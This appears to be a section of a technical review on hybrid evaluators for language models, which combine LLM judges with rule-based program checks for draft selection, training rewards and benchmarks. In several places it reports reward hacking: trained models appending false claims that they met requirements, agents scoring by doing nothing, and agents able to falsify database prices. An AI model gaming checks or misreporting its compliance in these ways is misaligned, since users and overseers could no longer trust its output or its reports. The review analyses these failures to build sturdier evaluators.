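Language models given a simple grading prompt did much worse than the trained scorer on the paper's benchmark of writing preferences, though all of these models are now old. The trained scorer chose correctly in 74.3% of pairs, OpenAI's o3 in 64.3% and GPT-4o in 40.9%. Much of GPT-4o's poor result came from preferring AI text to human text, a bias that doesn't matter when a language model wrote every draft. On one set of pairs where both texts were AI-written and ordinary users gave the ratings, o3 chose correctly in 59.6% and the trained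 scorer in only 51.0%.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found a similar weakness in marketing. When language models ranked other models' creative work, their rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less. The test compared models rather than drafts written for the same request, but it still gives a shop reason to check its judge against human judgements before trusting it with copywriting.

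Larger gains appear when another model assigns the final grade. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges choose among answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. Choosing from 4 answers raised the average grade by 7.8 points out of 100 compared with a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. However, the judge and the final grader used the same list of criteria for each question, and no person checked the results. The gains show that a judge can find answers that meet known criteria, which is easier than recognising good writing without them.

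The choice of judge can matter more than the number of drafts. Landesberg compared five judges on about 500 prompts with four responses each. Llama-3.3-70B achieved 18.6% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would give, and GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4%. Landesberg measured improvement using stored reference scores, which may not match what a reader would prefer.

It is less clear whether a judge should compare drafts or score them one at a time. Landesberg found that comparison helped greatly when choosing between two responses. But in a small test with four responses, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement by scoring each one and 68.6% by comparing every pair, which also used twice as much text. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested a knockout tournament in which judges vote on each match, each considering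 one aspect of quality. It beat both yes-or-no verdicts on the same aspects and general comparisons with the same amount of computation.

Judges are also less accurate at picking the best of many candidates than the better of two. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Some decline is inevitable, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and only one time in eight with eight. If a program can detect the flaws, a gate that removes flawed candidates first makes the judge's task easier by leaving fewer to choose from.

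## Experiments that use hybrids as training rewards

A mistake by an evaluator affects one result when it is choosing between finished drafts, but can change everything the model writes afterwards when its score is a training reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most of the experiments below use, a model writes several responses to one request and the evaluator scores each one. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge overrates mug descriptions that end with "This meets all your requirements". If one draft in a thousand ends that way, the mistake barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. But in training, each of those drafts earns an above-average reward, so the model writes more of them until the mistake is common.

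*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical advice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a reward that added up a language-model judge's verdicts on a checklist. The model's score on similar checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To see what the reward favoured, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation removed only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The language model judged every criterion, so the experiment tested ways of combining verdicts, not whether adding rule-based checks helps.

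### What code adds to a judge's reward

Peng and colleagues tested the benefit of programs more directly with VERIF. They trained an open model, TULU 3 SFT, on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The model wrote 16 responses to each instruction. Code scored a response 1 if it met all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and 0 otherwise. The judge, QwQ-32B, scored all the other constraints the same way. The reward was the average of the two scores.

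They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. The IFEval figure is the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction. The Multi-IF score is for the third turn of a conversation, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
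| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Hybrid with a weaker judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The hybrid beat the judge alone by two to three points on every benchmark. On IFEval, the difference was about 15 of 541 prompts. The paper reports one figure for each reward, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. IFEval also uses programs to grade responses, which favours a reward that uses programs. On CFBench, a reward that left the hard constraints unchecked scored one point higher than the full hybrid. That could easily be chance, but it suggests that code adds little when most of the constraints concern meaning.

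Using code checks alone as the reward gave the worst results on all three benchmarks and left the model four points below its starting score on CFBench. Peng and colleagues point out that about 77.7% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward did not measure most of what the instructions asked for.

The choice of judge affected IFEval scores more than the use of code did. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge lowered the score by 7.6 points, while replacing the code with QwQ-32B lowered it by 2.8. QwQ-32B alone therefore did better than the hybrid with Qwen2.5-72B, although that hybrid checked length, format and keywords with code. One possible reason is that the judge supplies half of the reward. A response that breaks a word limit but passes the judge earns 0.5, as does one that keeps to the limit but fails the judge, so a poor judge can offset a correct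 result from the code.

Rewards rose fastest when training used the judge alone, but the hybrid produced the better model. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to exploit than code. A team that compares evaluators only by how fast rewards rise could therefore choose the worse one.

The judge also takes a lot of computing time. QwQ-32B ran on eight H800 graphics processors and took about 180 seconds to grade each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to imitate QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge took 120 seconds per batch on a single processor, about a twelfth of the processor time. The model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ-32B as judge.

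Adding code checks doesn't reduce the computation needed for judging, because the judge still has to score every response. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative to averaging them. A response that failed the code checks would then get 0 regardless of the judge's score, so the software could skip the judge.

The same group had built an earlier hybrid, RewardAgent, described in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It adds checks to a conventional reward model, which is a language model trained on people's or other models' preferences to score each response. A router first decides which checks a request needs. In one check, a language model writes Python programs to test the hard constraints, and the score is the share that the response meets. Another check identifies factual differences between two responses and verifies them. The software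 adds these scores to the reward model's with equal weights and doesn't use the hard constraints as a gate.

RewardAgent was much more accurate at choosing the better of two responses when it used code to check them. With GPT-4o mini writing the checks, it chose correctly on 75.5% of the 444 pairs that the group later used in VERIF's pilot. When the same model scored responses directly instead, accuracy fell to 60.4%. RewardAgent also chose better responses than the reward model alone when selecting from 32 candidates.

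Peng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each of many fixed pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the responses that the evaluator scored highest and lowest formed the pairs. The model trained on pairs chosen by the reward model alone scored 52.7 on IFEval and 58.1 on CELLO, another test of complex instructions. The model trained on pairs chosen by RewardAgent scored 58.2 and 65.7. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 54.8% to 51.6% with the reward model alone and rose to 55.3% with RewardAgent.

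These gains depended on which model wrote the responses. When the pairs came from an existing collection written by other models, RewardAgent led by only 0.8 points on IFEval and trailed by 0.7 points on CELLO. The checks seem to have helped most when they graded the mistakes of the model being trained.

### A judge that runs programs

In ReVeR (Liu and Wang, October 2026), the judge can run programs itself. A 4-billion-parameter model writes the criteria from the request alone and labels each one a hard rule or a principle. A second model of the same size, the judge, grades one response at a time and can run up to three short Python programs.

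A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provided the training examples for both. It wrote criteria for 41,388 requests and graded two responses to each, without access to the dataset's label showing which response was preferred. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 cases where its scores agreed with the label. Hiding the label prevented the larger model from writing criteria to fit it.

After training, ReVeR chose the preferred response in 68.1% of pairs, averaged over 11 sets. An untrained model with the same access to Python averaged 57.0%, so access to Python alone did not explain ReVeR's score. Rubric-ARM, a judge with twice as many parameters that reads responses without running code, averaged 66.3%. ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM came mainly from instruction following, where it scored 81.4% to Rubric-ARM's 70.8% on pairs built from IFEval. On one set of ordinary chat, ReVeR scored 81.0% and Rubric-ARM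 scored 89.4%.

The quality scores were much less accurate than the hard rules. In about 41% of pairs, both responses met the same number of hard rules, so the choice depended on the principles. These favoured the preferred response only 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though such pairs may be harder for any judge.

The example with the letter p also shows a weakness of counting rules. ReVeR correctly ranked the response with 16 p's above the one with 13, but neither named a college, as the user had asked. Both also earned a point for the rule that any facts about the recommended college must be accurate, because they stated none. Used as a training reward, these scores would reward adding more p's to an answer that doesn't help the user.

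ReVeR was also good at choosing from many responses. When it picked the best of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average IFEval score was 85.1, 9.8 points above a single response and 3.7 above the best competing evaluator. On MulDimIF, another test of constraints, it reached 60.3, 11.1 points above a single response. ReVeR achieved 67% of the improvement that selecting with the benchmark's own programs would give on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, compared with 41% and 30% for the best competitor.

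Liu and Wang then used each evaluator as a GRPO reward for the same model. Rubric-RM is another judge that only reads the answers. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests, and its style-controlled score adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The last column shows how many IFEval answers end by stating that they meet the requirements.

| Reward | Strict IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Claims of compliance (of 541) |
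|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 56 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 2 |

With the first version, ReVeR's reward improved compliance but not general quality, and both Arena-Hard scores fell slightly. With DPO, the same evaluator raised the strict IFEval score to 77.1 and both Arena-Hard scores by one to two points, so the training method also affected the results.

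### False claims of compliance

The model trained with Rubric-ARM's reward gave the most preferred answers but complied least with instructions. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after adjustment for style. Its strict IFEval score fell by 8.7 points. Of its 541 answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to meet the requirements.

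The added text often caused the violation. The model reached 75.4 on IFEval's loose score, slightly above the untrained model's 74.5. That score can disregard opening lines, closing lines and bold marks, so most of the answers met their constraints apart from what the model had put around them. For the mug shop, a closing line such as "This description is under 50 words" would be useless and a likely reason for exceeding 50 words.

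A judge that only reads may believe such a claim, as Kruthof's judge may have believed the checklists at the end of research proposals. A program that counts words is unaffected by the claim. The judge may still believe claims about requirements it checks by reading, though the models trained with ReVeR made almost no claims.

The experiment doesn't prove that reading alone caused the problem. Rubric-RM also only reads, and the model trained with it made one claim in 541 answers. Rubric-ARM also differs from ReVeR in its size, how it learned to write criteria, and its use of pairwise comparisons. Liu and Wang trained each model only once. The evidence on capital letters, which a program can check easily, is more consistent. On MulDimIF, the untrained model broke 4% of the constraints on capitalization. The share rose to 34% after training with Rubric-RM's reward and 63% with Rubric-ARM's,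 but stayed between 4% and 7% with ReVeR's two versions.

### Training the model that writes the rules

The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer with its own reward. The reward was 1 if the preferred response scored higher than the other under the writer's criteria, and 0 otherwise, including ties.

This changed the criteria the rubric writer produced. On instruction-following requests, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and principles made up most of the difference. The share fell because ties between responses earn no reward. Two responses often meet the same number of hard rules, but a score from 0 to 100 nearly always separates them. Ties fell from 4.1% of pairs to 1.4%.

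Accuracy hardly changed, from 61.0% to 62.1%, but agreement with the criteria that experts had written for the same requests fell from 46.3 to 38.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missing and superfluous criteria. Some of the lost criteria were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters. A rule requiring Spanish doesn't help to choose between two training responses that are both in Spanish, but it is still essential when a later response is in English.

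Models trained with the new rubric writer's criteria had a higher average across the benchmarks with GRPO but a lower one with DPO, and their MulDimIF scores were lower with both. A safer design would set the hard rules from the wording of the request and train only the part that writes principles.

### Leaving the judge out of the reward

TripScore uses a language-model judge for part of its quality score, but Qu and colleagues trained with a GRPO reward that includes only the parts programs calculate. They expected a model in training to learn to exploit the judge, and they wanted faster training. They didn't train a version with the judge's scores for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving them out helped.

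They first trained a model with 14 billion parameters to imitate itineraries by GPT-5.4 that had passed the gate. From there, one version trained further on the best of five of its own itineraries, and another trained with GRPO. Travel experts then compared each version's plans with GPT-5.4's. The table shows how often the experts preferred GPT-5.4, so a lower figure is better for the smaller model:

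| Training of the smaller model | Simple requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| Imitation | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then its own best plans | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 47.7% | 51.3% |

Imitation accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. GRPO lowered GPT-5.4's win rate by a further 7 points on simple requests and 10 points on free-form ones, although the GRPO training used only simple requests. Qu and colleagues conclude that training on what programs can check is a sufficient foundation for general quality.

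That conclusion is too broad, because the program-based reward scores the pace of each day and the distance between attractions as well as feasibility. Pace and distance have the largest weights among TripScore's general qualities, and those weights came from experts' choices, so these two scores may partly explain why experts liked the results. A program can't measure the warmth of a mug description in the same way.

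The comparison also left out every request on which either plan had failed the gate, and every pair on which the three experts disagreed. Qu and colleagues ran each kind of training once. The final win rates don't differ significantly from 50%, but this doesn't prove that the two models are equally good. Qu and colleagues also didn't directly test the difference between GRPO and imitation.

### Keeping the judge's score within bands

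A less drastic way to limit a judge is to use its score only to rank responses that got the same result from the program. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that does this for mathematics. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and a reward model then scores the whole solution. For each problem, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to between −α and α for solutions that failed the program's check, and to between 1 − β and 1 + β for those that passed. If α and β are both 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges can't overlap if α + β is less than 1. The reward for reasoning steps that Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tried without success had no such guarantee.

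The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems. After an initial round of imitation, it had scored 48.2% on the tests with easily checked answers and 47.1% on the others. GPT-4o graded the second group by comparing the answers with reference solutions.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Program only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
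| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. It also led on average for a second, weaker model, by two to six points. The program alone did worst where it was least able to recognise correct answers. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, one version of the program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and another only 10.1%, though both accepted almost no wrong ones. When training uses such a program alone, a correct solution in an unexpected format gets the same reward as nonsense, but HERO can give it a higher reward than the other rejected solutions.

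Further experiments support this explanation. Grading only the failed solutions and giving every pass the same reward raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. Narrow bands worked best when the program was reliable, and wider ones helped when many correct answers failed the check. The choice of judge mattered a great deal in VERIF, but here a reward model ten times as large made no clear difference (62.8% against 62.0% on the easily checked tests), perhaps because the bands leave the reward model only a small part of the decision.

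HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 60.8%, compared with 58.3% when the program alone supplied the reward, so the bands account for most of the gain. All these results come from mathematics, where the reward model and the program both assess correctness, so they don't show that bands would work as well when the judge scores tone or style.

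### When every response fails

A strict gate can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. The training software compares each response with the average for its group, so if all of them score zero, none is above average and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all of them pass and earn 1. With a pass rate of p and G responses, the chance of such a wasted group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

if the responses are independent. Suppose a model meets each hard constraint 80% of the time and writes eight responses. The group is wasted about 4% of the time with five constraints, 40% with ten and 91% with twenty. Writing 16 responses lowers the figure for ten constraints to 16%, but at twice the cost. Real groups are wasted more often, because a model that fails a request once is likely to fail it again.

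*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested an extreme case in which an answer had to meet every criterion to earn any reward. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then received the same reward. The trained model scored about the same on the physicians' criteria as one trained with several smaller groups of criteria (36.9 against 36.8) and slightly worse on the checklists (33.5 against 35.0). The groups with identical rewards therefore wasted a lot of computation in that experiment but reduced quality only slightly.

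One remedy is to start with a model that already passes often. Qu and colleagues' untrained 14-billion-parameter model passed both of TripScore's gates on about 35% of simple requests, and imitation raised this to about 77% before GRPO began. TripScore's bands also help because a format failure earns less than a commonsense failure, so the model can learn to fix its format even from a group with no acceptable plan.

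ReVeR counts the rules a response meets, which also distinguishes between failing responses. A response that meets four of five hard rules earns more than one that meets three, though the count ignores how badly a response breaks each rule. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving partial credit for each group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, scoring 36.3 on the physicians' criteria.

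HERO ranks the failures by the reward model's score. This makes sense in mathematics, where a higher score should mean a solution closer to correct, but it could backfire with the mug descriptions. Suppose every draft is too long, and the judge gives a 55-word draft 40 for warmth and a 90-word draft 80. Ranking them by warmth would give the longer draft a higher reward and teach the model to write warm descriptions that don't fit on the label.

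Narrow bands may not prevent this. The usual form of GRPO, which Qu and colleagues describe, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If eight failed drafts have rewards spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, the best of them is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In a group where half the drafts pass and each pass earns 1, a passing draft is only about 1 standard deviation above. When every draft fails, the division cancels the width of the band, so the best failed draft can be reinforced more strongly than a passing draft in another group.

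When a program can measure a hard constraint, ranking failures by how far they are from passing is safer. The 55-word draft would then get a higher reward than the 90-word one, and warmth would affect the ranking only among drafts that fit the limit. As the model improves, more groups will consist entirely of passing drafts. Only the judge's score separates the drafts in those groups, so its accuracy matters most late in training.

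## Hybrids in benchmarks and in products

Benchmark designers and companies also use hybrids in their daily work. Published accounts of these systems are good evidence of how people build hybrids, what goes wrong and how long the checks take. They are weaker evidence that the design is worth the effort, because they rarely include results from a judge alone on the same task. Among the systems described here, only the planning tool has that comparison.

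### Zero for a collision

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of 1,490 tasks that professionals in 55 fields contributed from their own work. Its most common scoring method is "gate-and-score". In one group of tasks, an AI agent writes the instructions that steer a cutting machine as it makes a part. Machining software simulates the cut, and if the tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is 0. Otherwise a program compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with a reference part:

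score = 0.70 · (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 · (share within 2.0 mm)

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2 mm scores 0.86. The same part scores 0 if the tool hits a clamp, which makes sense because a collision on a real machine could ruin both the tool and the part.

Other gates check that the work is complete. One task asks the agent to transcribe an orchestral recording and hand in a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. In one run, the MIDI file was the only one the agent definitely exported, so it scored 0 and got no credit for the notes it transcribed. A missing printed score is a fair reason to fail the task, but a missing screenshot is a more doubtful one, since the screenshot seems to serve mainly as proof of how the agent worked and a customer would hardly miss it.

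Sun and colleagues use LLM judges as little as possible and reject any task they could score only by asking a model whether the result looks right. They give three reasons: a new version of the judge could change the ranking of agents without anyone noticing, general questions are too vague to separate nearly correct work from correct work, and anyone can rerun a program on saved output at no cost. In the published tasks, code alone scores 93.2% of the workflows, and a judge helps score the other 6.8%. Most of the benchmark therefore uses programs for both stages of a hybrid, the gate and the quality score that follows it.

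The judge mostly handles images and video, where it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code combines the answers. Some of these questions are gates. In a task about rebuilding a computer game, the judge checks whether the screenshot shows an "orange sun-like circle" in the top-left corner, which identifies the required software. Ramesh and Huang's design wouldn't allow a judge's answer to act as a gate. A question this narrow is probably safe, although a wrong "no" would still make the agent fail the whole task.

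### No credit for doing nothing

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe a way to generate business tasks together with the programs that grade them. They used it to make 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business system. A typical task is to fill a set of customer orders on time at the lowest cost. Programs inspect the database afterwards, with an average of 84 checks per task, and give a score out of 100:

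| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent left the required work untouched | 0 |
| At least one constraint broken | 0.25 · c |
| Every constraint met | 25 + 0.60 · o + 0.15 · h |

Here c is the percentage of constraints met, o measures how close the plan is to the best possible one, and h covers record-keeping, such as linking each purchase to the order it serves. A plan that breaks a constraint always scores below 25 and any other plan scores at least 25, so the scores fall into bands like TripScore's.

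The first row applies to two kinds of task that would reward inactivity without the hard zero. In repair tasks, a supplier has cancelled or a production line has failed, and the agent should mend the plan with as few changes as possible. An agent that does nothing makes the fewest changes. In screening tasks, the agent must identify orders that break company policy. One check is that nobody has invoiced the rejected orders, which is already true before the agent starts.

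The same thing can happen to any evaluator with many prohibitions. An empty mug description is within 50 words, contains no banned phrases and fails only because the price is missing. Rana and Ivanov cite an earlier finding that an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, another agent benchmark, by doing nothing. They tested their own checks with an agent that did nothing, which scored 0 on all 300 tasks, and by replaying a known best solution, which got full marks on all 300. Any team can run the same test by giving its evaluator an empty output and a known good one.

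In the second test, the best solutions and the checks come from the same formal specification, so if the specification misstates a business rule, the wrong solution still gets full marks.

Agents can also write to the records that the checks read. An agent could enter a low price on a purchase order to make its plan look cheap, so the program calculates the cost from the supplier's listed price instead. A separate check fails the order if the two prices differ.

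### Quality scores for passing plans only

In Rana and Ivanov's 15,000 trials, agents met every constraint 25.9% of the time and found the best possible plan 17.4% of the time. When they met every constraint, their average score for o was 93.4 out of 100. Rana and Ivanov conclude that agents do worse on harder tasks mainly because they break constraints rather than because they make poor trade-offs.

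The 93.4 average excludes almost three quarters of the attempts, though, and those were disproportionately on hard tasks. Given five attempts, coding agents fully solved 70.5% of the easy tasks but only 22.3% of the hard ones. Of the 300 tasks, 24 also have nothing to optimize, so any compliant plan gets 100. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would weigh costs on the tasks where they broke a constraint.

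*WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark of 150 trip-planning tasks in five European cities, reports quality in the same way. Its hard constraints concern time, such as entry slots, opening hours and travel between sights. Its quality score is the share of other requirements met, such as the correct total price and the right hotel, averaged over feasible plans only. Programs check these too, so there is no LLM judge. The last column below is calculated from the published figures:

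| Planner | Feasible plans | Quality of feasible plans | Quality if failures count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (30 tasks) | 77.86% | 84.76 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 32.67% | 85.34 | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, text | 21.33% | 73.22 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web pages as images | 14.00% | 77.61 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 8.00% | 83.19 | 6.7 |

Judged by the third column, GPT-5.2 plans trips slightly better than people do. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to improve when it has to read the information from images of web pages, even though this is harder than reading text. It produced 32 feasible plans from text and 21 from images, so its score may have risen because the more difficult trips were no longer counted, or by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score is based on 12 plans. These models are old now, but newer ones would raise the same problem.

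An invented example with ten tasks, three of them easy, shows how far a conditional score can mislead:

| | Three easy tasks | Seven harder tasks | Pass rate | Quality of passing plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner X | passes 3, average 90 | passes none | 30% | 90 |
| Planner Y | passes 3, average 95 | passes 5, average 70 | 80% | 79.4 |

Planner Y is better than X on the easy tasks and is the only one that can do any of the harder ones, yet its quality score is more than ten points lower. The five plans that X couldn't produce bring down Y's average.

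An evaluation has to report the pass rate beside the quality score, as *WorldTravel* does, so that readers can see that the two averages cover different tasks. To judge which planner writes better plans, readers also need the scores on the tasks that both planners passed, here 95 for Y and 90 for X, although these are likely to be the easy tasks. Counting failures as zero gives 63.5 for Y and 27 for X, which puts the planners in the right order but gives an infeasible plan the same score as a feasible plan of no quality.

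A company has the same problem if it tracks the average quality of only the outputs that pass its rule-based checks from month to month. If its model starts to pass those checks on harder requests, the average can fall even as the product improves.

In *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a trip for several simulated travellers who disagree. Nine program checks decide whether the final plan is valid. A judge scores quality on every task, even when the plan is invalid, by rating the conversation and how considerate the plan is. Its instructions are not to score anything that the programs already cover. GPT-5.1 got 85.2 out of 100 from the judge, but only 1.0% of its plans were valid. Qwen3.5-Plus got 62.2 and had the highest share of valid plans, 12.0%.

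Separate columns make this contrast easy to see. But Cheng and colleagues also report an average of four measures, including validity and the judge's score. On that average, GPT-5.1 leads Qwen3.5-Plus by 41.3 to 37.3. A reader who saw only the average would choose GPT-5.1, even though it almost never produces a plan that anyone could follow.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

When an evaluator's judgement is uncertain, a product can refer the case to a person, but a benchmark usually can't. Sedigin and colleagues built SAGE at Centific, a company whose clients send it long guidelines for labelling data. SAGE breaks these guidelines into separate rules and writes working documents from them, such as instructions for labellers.

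Each item first goes through program checks. There are 26 in total, of which 14 apply to rules and the others to examples and to questions about gaps in the guidelines. They confirm, for instance, that every required field is present and contains an allowed value. A judge then scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and completeness. The lowest of the five scores decides what happens next:

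| Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Automatic approval |
| 2 or 3 | A person reviews the rule |
| 1 | Rejection |

A rule with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.4, so it would be approved if the pass mark were an average of 4. SAGE's method sends it to a person instead, because the four high scores can't make up for the low one.

This approach requires more human review. If the judge wrongly scores a good rule below 4 on each quality 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, 23% of good rules will get at least one low score. That would be far too many false rejections if a low score rejected a rule automatically. Here, most of those rules are kept after someone spends a few minutes reviewing them.

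SAGE approved 71.4% of 3,896 rules automatically, sent 28.6% to people and rejected none. The program checks passed 99.1%, so the judge's scores determined nearly all of the routing. Unlike a word limit, these checks mainly ensure that the next piece of software can read the rule. The system can retry or correct an item that fails.

Sedigin and colleagues evaluate the finished documents with a weighted sum of four scores. Documents that total 4.0 or more are released, those from 3.5 to just under 4.0 go to a person, and those below 3.5 are blocked. A high score can offset a low one in the total, although each score also has its own pass mark.

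SAGE was also compared with a version that produced rules and documents in one pass. In that version, 15.7% of rules had no support in the guidelines, compared with 3.2% in SAGE. The simpler version also lacked the program checks, the judge, the removal of duplicates and the human review, so the comparison can't show what the hybrid evaluator contributed. Filtering by the checks and the judge can't explain the difference, because they discarded none of the 3,896 rules.

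### Letting users decide what is binding

In most hybrids, the developer or a model decides which requirements are hard. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves this to the user. Someone planning a family trip to Venice might enter "children must wear flotation devices for water activities" as a hard constraint and "keep a relaxing pace" as a soft one.

For each hard constraint, a language model translates the sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. Software then translates the result back into ordinary English so the user can approve or delete it. After the system writes three candidate plans, another model converts each one into a formal description. A model checker, a program that goes through every state a system can reach, then lists the rules each plan breaks. An LLM judge gives each plan one to five stars for the soft constraints.

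The software sorts the plans by the number of hard constraints they break, not by their stars. Plans with violations stay on the list, so the user decides which ones to eliminate.

The model checker is deterministic, but language models write both of its inputs. One user required that someone give the cook a snack during the cooking. The translation left out when the snack had to be given, so a snack the night before would have passed. On 36 rules, the translations were 83% similar to handwritten versions, based on the number of characters that differed. Many differences were harmless changes of wording, so this figure isn't the share of rules translated correctly.

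Twelve people then planned a trip, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. The version with only soft constraints amounts to a judge working alone:

| Full version compared with | Users' ratings of the full version | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints of either type | More useful and satisfying, better output | Fewer |
| Hard constraints only | More useful and satisfying | More |
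| Soft constraints only | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.018) |

The hybrid didn't get significantly better ratings than the judge alone, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a study of 12 people. Users needed fewer rounds of fixing with the hybrid. Lee and colleagues attribute this kind of reduction to the hard constraints, which spared users from checking the plans themselves.

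Waiting may also explain some of this. A model check took about three minutes, so a 15-minute session allowed about five, while the judge answered quickly. Users made the fewest changes when they had only hard constraints, and they said that slow checks and rigid rules discouraged them from trying things. Fewer rounds can mean that the plan was right sooner or that the user gave up on improving it. Outsiders didn't grade the final plans in the study, though their grades would have helped to show which explanation was right.

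The interviews suggest that a false pass is worse when the user has marked the requirement as hard. Users expected the judge to miss some preferences, but six were more frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or overlooked a violation. One said that a single rule the system kept missing was a "deal breaker". Another asked how a plan could get five stars when it broke hard constraints. The stars covered only soft constraints, so separate scores need clear labels if users will see them.

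In a second study, six professionals used the full version for their own work, such as scheduling a building site or allocating a grant. They relied far more on hard constraints, which covered budgets, deadlines and regulations. They often left the soft constraints blank, so a judge of soft qualities would have had little to assess.

### Advice from model developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice for developers who build evaluators. In an undated guide, Anthropic calls grading by code "by far the best grading method" where the task allows it, because it is fast and reliable, but adds that many evaluations don't allow it.

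OpenAI's reference pages describe a "multigrader", which runs several graders and combines their results with a formula that the developer writes. Developers can use one to calculate the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning. One of OpenAI's examples tests whether a model called the right software function with the right arguments:

score = 0.5 · (function name correct) + 0.5 · (arguments correct)

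This is a compensatory rule, so a call to the wrong function earns half marks if its arguments match. Both parts of the example are exact text comparisons, and according to the accompanying note, the argument comparison can be too strict. It gives no credit for "1" where the key has "1.0", or for a state's abbreviation where the key has the full name.

### Cost, speed and upkeep

None of these accounts compares the resources a hybrid uses with those a judge alone uses on the same outputs. The figures they do give show that the program isn't always the easier part to run. Counting words takes almost no time, but U-Define's model checker took about three minutes. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 11.5% of the published workflows run their scoring code on the virtual machine where the agent worked, mostly because the check needs special software such as a commercial machining package.

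Human review can also take up much of the time. For one complex document, Sedigin and colleagues measured 47 to 54 minutes of computing and 23 to 31 minutes of human review with SAGE. The managers who used to do this work estimated that it would take them 1,423 minutes by hand. The saving is clearly large, but its size depends on that estimate, and SAGE's times cover the whole process of reading, writing and evaluating.

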